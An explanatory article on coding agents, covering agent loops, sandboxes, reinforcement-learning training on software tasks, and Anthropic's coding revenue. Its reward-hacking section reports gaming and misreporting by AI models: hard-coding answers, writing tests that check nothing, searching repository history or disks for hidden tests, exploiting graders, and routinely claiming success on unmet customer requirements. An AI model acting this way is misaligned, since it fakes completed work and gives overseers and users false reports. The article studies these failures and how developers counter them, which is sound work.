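# How frontier AI development turned to coding and agents, and how coding agents became consumer products

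## What is a coding agent, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by writing and running its own commands and programs. The best known are Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, and Codex, from its competitor OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. Both appeared in early 2025 as tools for professional programmers. In 2026 the two companies used the same technology to build Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work for people who do not program.

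A chatbot produces text for a person to act on. If someone asks one how to merge twelve spreadsheets, it gives them instructions, or perhaps code, and they have to do the rest. A coding agent given the same request opens the files, merges them and saves the result. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its Claude Code glossary, writing that chat assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself".

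### The model, the harness and the loop

The model is the part of a coding agent that the AI company trains. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are units of a few characters. Companies price and measure a model's work by the tokens it generates, called output tokens. A model alone cannot open a file or send an email. It needs a harness, the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, runs them, selects what goes into the model and shows the results to the user. In Anthropic's usage, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. An agent is a model and a harness together, with the model using tools in a loop to take actions towards a goal. A coding agent is one whose main tools are a file editor and a command line, the window (also called a "terminal" or "shell") where a user types instructions to a computer instead of clicking on icons.

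Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs. When a person types a request, the harness puts it at the end of a much longer text, the prompt. The prompt also contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first, any instructions the user keeps on file, and the name of the working folder. From this, the model generates either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness perform one action. Bolin's example is "run ls and report the output", where `ls` is the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the list of files to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, which generates either another tool call or its answer.

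The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool. Everything from the user's message to that point is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The model only generates text that names an action. The harness carries out the action, which is why limits on an agent can be built into the harness.

Codex keeps nothing on OpenAI's servers between calls to the model, so the harness sends the entire record again every time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a turn of 100 steps ends with a record of 100,000 tokens but has sent about five million in total. Bolin explains that the servers can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so that computing work grows linearly rather than quadratically. A harder limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. When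 the record nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this summary can lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. An instruction such as "do not change the originals", given at the start of a long job, may therefore be missing by the end unless it is also in a file that the harness reloads.

Two further terms concern what an agent may do. A sandbox is an enclosure that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces it. Permission is the rule for when the harness must get a go-ahead before an action. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, lists three common settings for the enclosure:

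- `read-only`: the agent can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write`: it can also edit files and run routine commands within the folder it is working in.
- `danger-full-access`: no sandbox restrictions apply.

OpenAI says the agent has no network access by default. But according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only commands that go through Codex's own command line, so tools the user adds from elsewhere, such as a link to an outside service, have to enforce their own limits.

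Permission for a coding agent to act used to come from a person clicking "yes". Claude Code's manual mode still requires this before every file edit and command. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions, allows most of them and blocks those it classes as risky, so an action can be approved without any human having seen it.

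### Forty receipts

Suppose someone has a folder of 40 photographs of receipts from a work trip and asks a coding agent to make an expense spreadsheet. On a Mac, the turn might go like this.

| What the agent requests | In plain words | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `ls receipts` | List the files in the folder | 40 names, IMG_2041.jpg to IMG_2080.jpg |
| `tesseract receipts/IMG_2041.jpg stdout` | Read the text in the first photograph with a free text-recognition program | `command not found: tesseract` |
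| `brew install tesseract` | Download and install that program | The program is in place, after the user's approval |
| `for f in receipts/*.jpg; do tesseract "$f" "$f"; done` | Do the same for every photograph and save the text | 40 text files |
| Create the file `make_sheet.py` | Write a short program that finds the shop, date and total in each text and puts them in a spreadsheet row | The new file |
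| `python3 make_sheet.py` | Run that program | `39 rows. No total in IMG_2063.jpg` |
| `cat receipts/IMG_2063.jpg.txt` | Show the text of the odd receipt | A German receipt, with the total after the word "Summe" |
| Edit `make_sheet.py` | Accept "Summe" as well as "Total" | The corrected file |
| `python3 make_sheet.py` | Run it again | `40 rows` |

After the last result the model generates a message saying that the spreadsheet is ready, and the turn is over. (Many current models can read photographs directly, and an agent might skip the text-recognition program altogether.)

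The first error occurs because a program is missing. The harness adds the error message, "command not found", to the prompt like any other result, and the model then generates a command to install the program. That command needs internet access and writes outside the receipts folder. Codex's default sandbox allows neither, so the harness pauses and shows the command to the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model would decide whether to run the command.

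The second error comes from the agent's own program, which looked for the word "Total" and did not find it. Here the agent needs nobody's approval. It reads the receipt, finds the German word and changes the program.

The third mistake in the sequence produces no error message. The German receipt is in euros. If the others are in dollars, the program has put a euro amount into a column of dollars, and the loop ends as it would with a correct spreadsheet. The agent might catch this if it compared the rows with the photographs before stopping, but the loop doesn't require this check.

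### Why a command line goes further than a menu of tools

The agent had no tool for reading receipts, in German or any other language, so it wrote one. Most agents instead choose from a set of actions that a developer has defined in advance. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) gives the example of a simple banking agent that can read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer. If a customer asks that agent in which month she spent most on trains, it cannot answer unless a developer foresaw the question and built a fifth tool. A coding agent with access to the same records could write a ten-line program that sorts the payments by month.

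The tool definitions that Bolin prints from Codex show the difference. One sample tool can only fetch the weather forecast for an American state. The definition of the command-line tool is hardly longer, with one required field for the command and optional fields for such things as the folder to run it in and a time limit. But the command field accepts anything that one can type at a command line, including a command that installs new software or runs a program the model has just written. In one experiment, Ivanov and colleagues gave an agent only a command line, login details for a company's business-management database and rough examples of five of its record types. The agent worked out the rest by querying the system, and on simple jobs it created sales orders and invoices correctly. They also cite an earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, on tasks unrelated to programming, in which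 an agent that acted by writing Python scripts had a success rate 20% higher than agents that called tools through structured text.

A fixed menu of tools still has an advantage, because each tool can include its own checks. The banking agent's transfer function, for example, can reject a forbidden transfer regardless of the model's output. An agent that writes its own database commands may bypass those checks. Protection then depends on the sandbox, the permission rules, any rules the database enforces, and how well the model follows its instructions.

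### From code completion to Claude Code and Codex

AI help with programming began as a kind of autocomplete. In June 2021 GitHub (2021), the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, opened a preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or entire functions as the programmer typed. Copilot ran on an OpenAI model called Codex. OpenAI retired that model in 2023, according to *Your Robot Dev Team*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI later reused the name for its agent, so "Codex" means the model in an article from 2022 and the agent in one from 2026.

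Chat assistants came next, with ChatGPT in late 2022. They could write a whole program on request or explain a bug, but the programmer had to copy the code into an editor, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat, all of which a harness now does.

Systems that fed the results of a model's actions back to it appeared in 2024. In March, the start-up Cognition presented Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes it as having a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox. SWE-agent, a research system, followed within weeks and showed how much a model's performance depends on the harness. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 fixed about 1.7% of a set of real software problems when it only received relevant extracts of the code, and about 12.5% when SWE-agent gave it a well-organised way to work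 with files and commands.

The large AI companies entered the field the following year. On 24 February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced a limited preview of what the company called its first agentic coding tool. It ran in the terminal and could search and edit code, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog, pointed out that the ability to both change code and run the tests is important because it lets a tool keep correcting its own work. Anthropic also said it would use the preview to learn how developers use Claude for coding and to improve later models.

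OpenAI followed on 16 April with Codex CLI (command-line interface). Willison thought it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code, except that anyone could inspect and reuse its source code. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, noted that OpenAI had not released a significant open-source tool since 2019. A month later, the company added a version of Codex to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's servers, so users could hand over a job without tying up their own computers. Google released its own command-line agent, Gemini CLI, the same year.

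By then chatbots were changing too. ChatGPT can browse the web and run code, and people also use Codex just to talk. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from inside OpenAI, found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called an external tool in the week before 11 June 2026. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is rough, since a chatbot may call a tool in a simple conversation and some agentic work needs few tools. It also counts a turn with one web search the same as a turn with two hundred commands. The study found a clearer difference in what people ask for. Codex users mostly hand over work, such as fixing a fault, drafting a document or analysing data, and less often ask for advice on how to do it themselves.

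## Why can models be trained to code more easily than to do most other work?

Models can be trained to code more easily than to do most other work mainly because a computer can check a program by running it. A language model first learns from a vast amount of existing text, which contains contracts and budgets as well as programs. Companies then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes millions of scores. A contract's score has to come from a lawyer or from a guess at what a lawyer would think, but an automatic test can often score a program within seconds or minutes. A score from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

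The method worked on mathematics and programming puzzles. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run in which the model had no human solutions to copy. Automatic checks compared its mathematics answers with the known ones and ran its programs against prepared test cases. The model's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But each puzzle needs only one short answer, while an agent repairing a fault in a real project may have to find the right place among thousands of files and fix it without breaking anything else. Developers therefore needed a different kind of exercise.

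An early attempt, SWE-RL, scored a model's repair by its similarity to the one a programmer had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the resulting model solved 41.0% of a standard set of real software problems. But a correct repair gets few points under this method if it looks different from the programmer's. Later systems mostly run tests instead.

### From a repaired bug to a training task

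Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that also stores its earlier versions. A user who finds a fault describes it in an issue. Whoever fixes the fault often adds tests, short programs that check whether the repaired code works as it should. The history of a public repository therefore contains many ready-made exercises, each with a problem, the code before the fix, a solution, and a way to check other solutions.

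*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how AI developers turn this history into training tasks. Suppose users of a calendar program reported that weekly events vanish when the clocks change, and a programmer later fixed the fault. The developers copy the repository as it was before the fix and give the model the users' report. They hide the fix and its tests. When the model stops, the grading software runs the hidden tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

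Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, so they show whether the fault has gone. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they catch repairs that break something else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on how the American company Reflection trained a model for coding and agent work, calls these "fail-to-pass" and "pass-to-pass" tests. Reflection runs the tests on the old code and on the real fix before it accepts a task.

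Getting the old code to run can be the harder job, because a program from 2019 may need the 2019 versions of other software. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a check that only confirms that a command finished without an error may approve a setup in which the intended tests never ran. Reflection also gives this work to agents. An agent reads the project's list of required software, tries to install it, writes the checking program, and keeps correcting both until they run.

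A test can run properly and still misjudge a solution. It might require a function name that the issue never mentions, and so fail a correct repair, or check so little that half a repair passes. *SWE-RM* (2025) warns that automated pipelines produce most of this training data and that nobody has checked the quality of the tests. Reflection used AI reviewers to look for these flaws in its own tasks. One reviewer looked for reasonable solutions that the tests wrongly rejected and, where practical, built one and ran it. Another wrote incomplete or incorrect solutions to see whether they would pass. The company threw out tasks that failed these reviews.

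Developers can also create tasks themselves. Reflection had an agent pick a substantial feature of a working program, remove it together with its tests, and describe the missing behaviour as a task. With methods like these, the supply of tasks has grown quickly. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces this growth from SWE-Gym, an early collection of real issues, through SWE-smith, with tens of thousands of artificial bugs, to SWE-Universe, which showed that a million real tasks are feasible. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, describes more than 10,000 environments built from real issues in nine programming languages. Reflection started with several million tasks of all kinds, including mathematics and office work, and kept nearly one million.

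### What eight attempts at one bug can teach

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the bug may have been trivial. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple way round this, which DeepSeek used again for R1 and Reflection adapted for Beam. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

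Here r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the rewards of the whole group. The result, A, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the text of that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the calendar bug and two pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. A pass therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other results gives:

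| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on training. But if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts the company paid for. The standard deviation is also zero in this case, so *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

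Tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves. At the start of Reflection's training run, the model could reliably solve about 10% of the competition programming problems. By the end it could solve about 70%, so it had little left to learn from most of them. Late in the run, the company introduced a harder set of software tasks. From shortly before that change to the end of the run, the model's success rate on DeepSWE, a separate set of software problems, rose from 35% to 41%. Some of that gain may have come from more training rather than from the harder tasks.

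*DAPO* (2025) automated part of the matching. Its training software drops every task on which all attempts got the same result and draws new ones until the batch is full. The model reached the same performance faster with this filter, but the filter also removes hard tasks most of the time. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time, and the task will be dropped. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for pushing training towards problems of middling difficulty and gives hard tasks more attempts instead.

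*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds a mathematical objection. On a hard task, a group that contains a success nearly always contains failures too, so the filter keeps it. Most failures, however, are in groups with no success. Removing those groups gives more weight to the failures in the groups that remain. As a result, the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it happened to produce more than it learns to repeat the rare right one.

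### Cheap copies, exact errors and a way back

Mathematics also has answers that a computer can check, so verifiable rewards cannot be the whole explanation. The September 2025 Interconnects blog post *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* points out that very few people benefit directly from better theoretical mathematics. Code is useful to more people and has several practical advantages as training material.

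One reason coding is easier to train is that open repositories make the record of the work public, including finished programs, mistakes, complaints about them and corrections. Law firms have similar records in their drafts and partners' comments, but keep them confidential.

Another reason is that developers can copy the environment in which the model works. A container image packages a project with all the software it needs, and a company can start as many identical copies as its computers can run. Reflection's model made over 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about 40 a second, on roughly 10,500 specialised chips. By contrast, nobody can have a lawyer negotiate the same contract with the same opponent eight times from the same starting point. Still, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that attempts at software tasks are expensive to run because each needs many model calls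 and tool runs.

An agent writing code also gets exact feedback while it works. Ivanov and colleagues had an agent run a fictional company through its business software. The software returned an error the agent could act on when it used a wrong field name or sent badly formed data, but accepted entries that broke company policy or followed an unnecessarily expensive plan.

Mistakes in a copy also don't last, whereas an email to a client can't be unsent. If an agent deletes the whole project, it destroys only one container, and the next attempt starts from a fresh one.

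### When the reward arrives after six hours

Even code is awkward to train on when agents work through long chains of actions, as the coding agents that companies sell do. In Reflection's run, half the attempts finished within about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour. But in about one training step in five, at least one attempt lasted over six hours, and an attempt that long still received only a single score of 1 or 0.

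The basic form of the method, as described in *DeepSeekMath*, applies that one result evenly, giving every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent runs 200 commands and fixes the calendar bug, the command that located the fault gets +1.73, and so do the commands from the hour it spent in the wrong file. Over many attempts, useful steps should appear more often in the successful ones, but identifying them this way is slow. *SWE-RM* lists the sparse reward, long records and the cost of running the code as reasons why training on software improves slowly.

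Several papers from 2026 try to give credit for what an agent does during a task. *SWE-MILE* assigns credit for milestones within a long task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* keeps the test result and adds a smaller score for how the agent behaved. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* relies on being able to copy a coding environment in the middle of a task. In principle, a developer could restart the agent several times from just before a certain step and several times from just after it, then compare how often the two sets of runs pass. This is rarely possible in office work outside a simulation.

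Reflection mainly worked on reducing the time spent waiting for the slowest attempt in a batch. Its software updates the model while long attempts are still running, so an attempt may begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one. The company also sets a time limit for each kind of task and discards attempts that exceed it. As a result, the longest jobs, which customers would most like to hand over, probably contribute less to training than their number suggests.

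### Reward hacking: passing the test without doing the work

The formula rewards any attempt that passes the tests, even if it doesn't fix the bug. Suppose one of the six failed attempts at the calendar bug had passed this way. Three of the eight attempts would then have a reward of 1, and the fake repair would get an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two real ones. If the bug were so hard that no attempt fixed it, and only the fake repair passed, the fake would get +2.65. Training would then push the model towards the fake repair more strongly than it pushed towards the real repairs in the original example.

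Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. A model can learn to do this without any intention to deceive, if the check has a gap and the model makes enough attempts to find it. In experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model that could replace the function that tested its code learned tricks such as hard-coding a few answers and writing tests that check nothing.

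Coding tasks can also leak their answers. Git, the program that most repositories use to store their history, keeps old and abandoned versions for a long time. If a developer copies a repository and resets it to the day before a fix, the copy may still contain the fix. An agent can then look it up and use it to pass the hidden tests.

Gui tested whether commercial and open models look for such answers even when there are none to find. He gave them 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system, with three attempts at each. He blocked the network and removed the later project history, but nearly every model still searched for the solution. The agents typically began by trying to solve the task themselves and searched the project's history when they got stuck. Some also searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They rarely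 searched for solutions to easier problems.

Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. The link with difficulty fits this explanation, since a leaked answer would have helped most on hard tasks. But he examined only finished models, so his experiment cannot show where the habit came from. Not every such search is improper. A programmer who meets a bug should check whether somebody has already fixed it, so Gui counts ordinary browsing of the history as honest and treats the mildest searches as low in severity. That defence is much weaker for an agent that searches a disk for the tests it is about to take.

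Developers now spend much of their effort on closing such gaps. Reflection and the developers of KAT-Coder both strip later history out of the repositories. Reflection also runs the hidden tests on a separate computer that the agent cannot alter. It had an agent try to cheat on its command-line tasks and deleted the tasks where the cheating worked. During training, a second model read each software repair that had passed and looked for signs of hacking. If it found any, the repair scored no better than a failure. Reflection had to revise the second model's instructions during the run, as the model being trained discovered new hacks.

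### Work that has no test

A program can check that a legal memo cites real cases and is under ten pages, but not whether its advice is sound. Experienced lawyers may disagree about that, and a court may take years to settle the matter or never do so. A family budget is also hard to judge, even though it consists of numbers. A program can check that the columns add up and that spending stays below income, but a budget can pass both checks by leaving out the children's dental bills, and two families with the same income may rightly want different budgets.

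DeepSeek met this problem when it trained R1 to be generally helpful. No rule can score helpfulness, so the company trained a separate model to predict which of two answers is better, using 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. It used the resulting scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Because of the same risk, DeepSeek did not use learned graders for mathematics and code.

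Since then, developers have tried to make more kinds of work automatically checkable. One way is to choose office tasks whose results are recorded in a database. In a test by Ivanov and colleagues, a customer needs 40 office chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, another needs 30, and the company must keep a profit margin of 25%. When the agent has finished, a program compares the company's database with the correct end state. It checks whether the orders meet the limits, whether the plan is the cheapest, whether the records link to each other and whether the agent followed company policy. Ivanov and colleagues used the test to evaluate agents, but the same kind of check can supply a training reward.

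Reflection trains on some tasks of this type, with 1,107 different tools and often a simulated customer who answers the agent's questions. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes EnvScaler, a system that automatically generates such environments and the rules for checking them. The developers of GLM-5 also automated checks for presentations. Their model writes slides as web pages, and software displays them and checks the layout. Such a check could catch text running off the edge of a slide, but it would probably miss a slide that makes the wrong point.

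Another approach is to rewrite questions so that their answers can be checked. Reflection had a model rewrite questions from science forums, so that a request to derive the moment of inertia of a disk became a request to state it. Graders were still inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s when the stored answer was 3.5 m/s, so the company had to add the required precision and units to the questions. It left out questions that asked for a proof or a written explanation, although an explanation is usually what a lawyer's client pays for.

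For reports, spreadsheets and presentations, Reflection used rubrics, which are lists of separate, weighted criteria. A rubric for a memo might include "gives the correct filing deadline" and "notices that clause 9 contradicts clause 4". To make a task, an agent starts with a real professional document and an occupation, then writes a manager's request, a few reference files, an example of a good answer and the rubric. During training, another model opens the finished files, checks the calculations and sources, and marks each criterion. The reward is 1 if the weighted total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The training formula then uses this reward in the same way as it does for fixing a bug.

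The hard part is now the rubric and the model that applies it. Reflection had a different family of models review the tasks that had already passed its own quality control, and only about 42% of them passed this second review. It also had two graders assess the same documents, one for whether they met the criteria and the other for whether they would do the job the manager wanted done. Where the graders disagreed, the rubric was probably missing something.

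Another part of the same project shows how a grader can go wrong. Reflection wanted its model to admit when it was unsure of a fact, so a grading model gave the most points for confident correct answers, fewer for hesitant correct ones and the fewest for confident errors. The grader had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model in training learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to a cruder scheme that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

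Model graders are used in coding too. *SWE-RM* reports that the finer scores of a grader that reads code without running it can speed up training and improve the result. But in Reflection's software tasks, the grader can only take a reward away after the tests have passed, so even if it is too lenient, the code must still pass the tests to earn a reward. In the office tasks, the grader also gives the reward, and no test checks the work. If the grader misses a wrong deadline in a persuasive memo, the memo earns full marks, and training then makes the model more likely to write memos like it.

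Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the difference in feedback already affects how coding agents do office work. Their agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had met the customer's requirements. They suggest that training on code had taught it to treat a program that runs without errors as a finished job, though they did not test this explanation.

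## Why did AI companies make coding the centre of their competition?

AI companies made coding the centre of their competition mainly because it was the first agent work that customers bought on a large scale. They also use coding models to build their next models, and they expect that an agent that can program will also do most other computer work. The sales are well documented, but there is little evidence of the benefit to research beyond Anthropic's own figures. It is too early to tell whether people who do not program will pay as much as people who do.

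### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding?

Anthropic's annual run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and over $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion by 31 October.

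A run rate can overstate a company's annual revenue because it multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, and that month may be unusually good. Willison (2026) defended these figures against people who dismissed them because they came from Anthropic. Willison argued that inventing them would have been securities fraud, since Anthropic had given them to investors, and that the real figures would come out when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. That happened in October, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before such a sale.

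| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $18.8bn | – |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $46.4bn | 147% |
| July to September | $16.9bn | $67.6bn | 46% |

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives the revenue for the first two quarters, and Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure, using the amended prospectus of 2 November. Four times the revenue for April to June is $46.4 billion, very close to the run rate Anthropic had announced in May, so Willison's trust was justified.

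The share of this money that comes from coding is harder to determine. Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* reports that Claude Code reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months of its release. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) put it at over $2.5 billion, more than twice the level at the start of the year. That was about 18% of the whole company's run rate, which was $14 billion according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. Claude Code was also growing faster than the rest of the company. It had added more than $1.25 billion since the start of the year, at least a quarter of the company's $5 billion increase.

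Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is higher than 18%, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools. Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that appeared in 2023, lets users switch between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. When they choose Claude, Anthropic earns money from coding that does not count as Claude Code revenue. Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Anthropic does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they sell coding tools.

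The revenue table in the prospectus doesn't show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding either, because it divides revenue by how customers pay. In the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion came from customers who pay by usage and $3.2 billion from subscriptions, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing. Both sums include coding, since customers can pay for Claude Code by usage or get it through a subscription. The February share also may not hold for the $47 billion of May, because the company more than tripled in size in between.

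Other companies publish less about their revenue. In March 2026, Hindustan Times' *The trillion dollar race to automate our entire lives* reported that Cursor's annualised revenue had doubled in three months to more than $2 billion. OpenAI declined to say what Codex earned. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's would count some money twice, because Cursor pays Anthropic to use Claude.

### Why an agent earns more than a chatbot

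An agent sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step, so one job can use millions of tokens, while a chat uses a few thousand. A person can also run many agents at once. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told the Hindustan Times that he has one conversation at a time with a chatbot but could have 15 to 50 with agents in Cowork, and that AI companies therefore sell him much more computing.

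According to Anthropic's prospectus, business users on its Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. This compares the heaviest users in one group with the average user in the other, so it does not show that a typical programmer brings in 20 times as much as a typical office worker. If the remaining 95% of Claude Code users spent only $75 each, the average for the whole group would be 0.05 × $1,500 + 0.95 × $75, or about $146, roughly twice the figure for the others. The real gap may be much larger.

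High sales also don't guarantee a profit. In March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were offering heavy users about $1,000 worth of tokens in a plan that cost $200 a month. The Hindustan Times article compares this to the years when Uber and Lyft sold rides below cost to push each other out of the market. Anthropic's finances have improved. According to 极客公园, it earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. 极客公园 also reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, $974 million. A larger loss in the first quarter left it with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). These accounts cover all of Anthropic's products, so the coding plans could still be losing money.

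Even an unprofitable coding plan may pay off if it brings in other business. Anthropic's prospectus, as summarised by 极客公园, describes software developers as the people who get Claude into a company. They understand how systems work, colleagues trust their opinion of technical tools, and they often press for new ones. IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) explains how sales can grow from there. A firm that starts by building its own software on Claude can next give its engineers Claude Code, and then give Cowork to everyone else. More than half of the customers who spend at least $100,000 a year now use both the developer platform and Anthropic's own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. This increase fits the account, but it doesn't show which product a customer bought first.

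Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is approaching saturation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, offers other explanations: users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's newest model was impressive, and some people think customers use less AI in the summer. The later run rate of $81 billion is a fifth higher than the third-quarter average, so demand was still growing in October. Nobody has published figures showing whether programmers or other customers accounted for that growth.

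### Do coding models speed up AI research?

Anthropic's engineers were using its coding agent before the company sold it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, began it as a side project in autumn 2024. So many engineers used it that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing them to, Cherny told Ghaffary. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was only $386 million. Coding earned billions later, so that money cannot explain why Cherny's colleagues adopted the tool, but it helps explain why Anthropic kept going and why other companies followed.

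Anthropic now tells investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next one and that the gains compound. thezvi considers this the company's core business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. If the gains do compound, a company that falls behind in coding will fall behind in everything else its models do. Competitors therefore have a reason to invest in coding even if they are unsure that the gains compound.

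According to the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also calculated that its own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

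None of these figures measures how fast research is going. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for results and working out what they mean. If Claude did all the coding instantly, the same research would take 60% as long, making her about 1.67 times as fast, whether Claude wrote twice as much code as before or 45 times as much. The gain would be larger if Claude also did some of her other work. Anthropic reports that Claude does, including running experiments, preparing training data and automating safety audits, but the figures in Rai's report don't isolate how much that work affects research speed.

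The rise in internal usage is also ambiguous, since it could mean that Claude does far more useful work or that employees use it more freely. According to the filing, Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while its quarterly revenue became 86 times as large. The company gives Claude part of the credit, but revenue per employee also rises when customers want more of a product, even if the people who make it work no faster.

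More code also means more to check. Between March and April 2026, three bugs affected nearly everyone who used Claude Code, and two of them lasted at least two weeks. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) attribute the bugs to Claude and think it probably also helped find their cause. A count of the code written leaves out the time people spend finding and fixing such errors, though the errors do not cancel the gains from faster coding.

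Anthropic has an interest in persuading investors that its lead will grow by itself. False figures in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the reported share of code that Claude wrote deserves some trust. The claim that the gains compound deserves less, because the company presents it as a belief. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that using AI to build more capable AI could be a considerable safety risk, particularly if it speeds up progress.

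### The expectation that coding leads to general agents

In September 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on his blog Interconnects that coding was a route to broader agents. In his view, the quality of chat had been good enough since GPT-4 and was no longer improving much, and AI had not yet proved itself enough in original science for companies to train towards it. Coding was still improving in ways that ordinary users could notice, so a company could use it to show them the difference between its new model and the old one.

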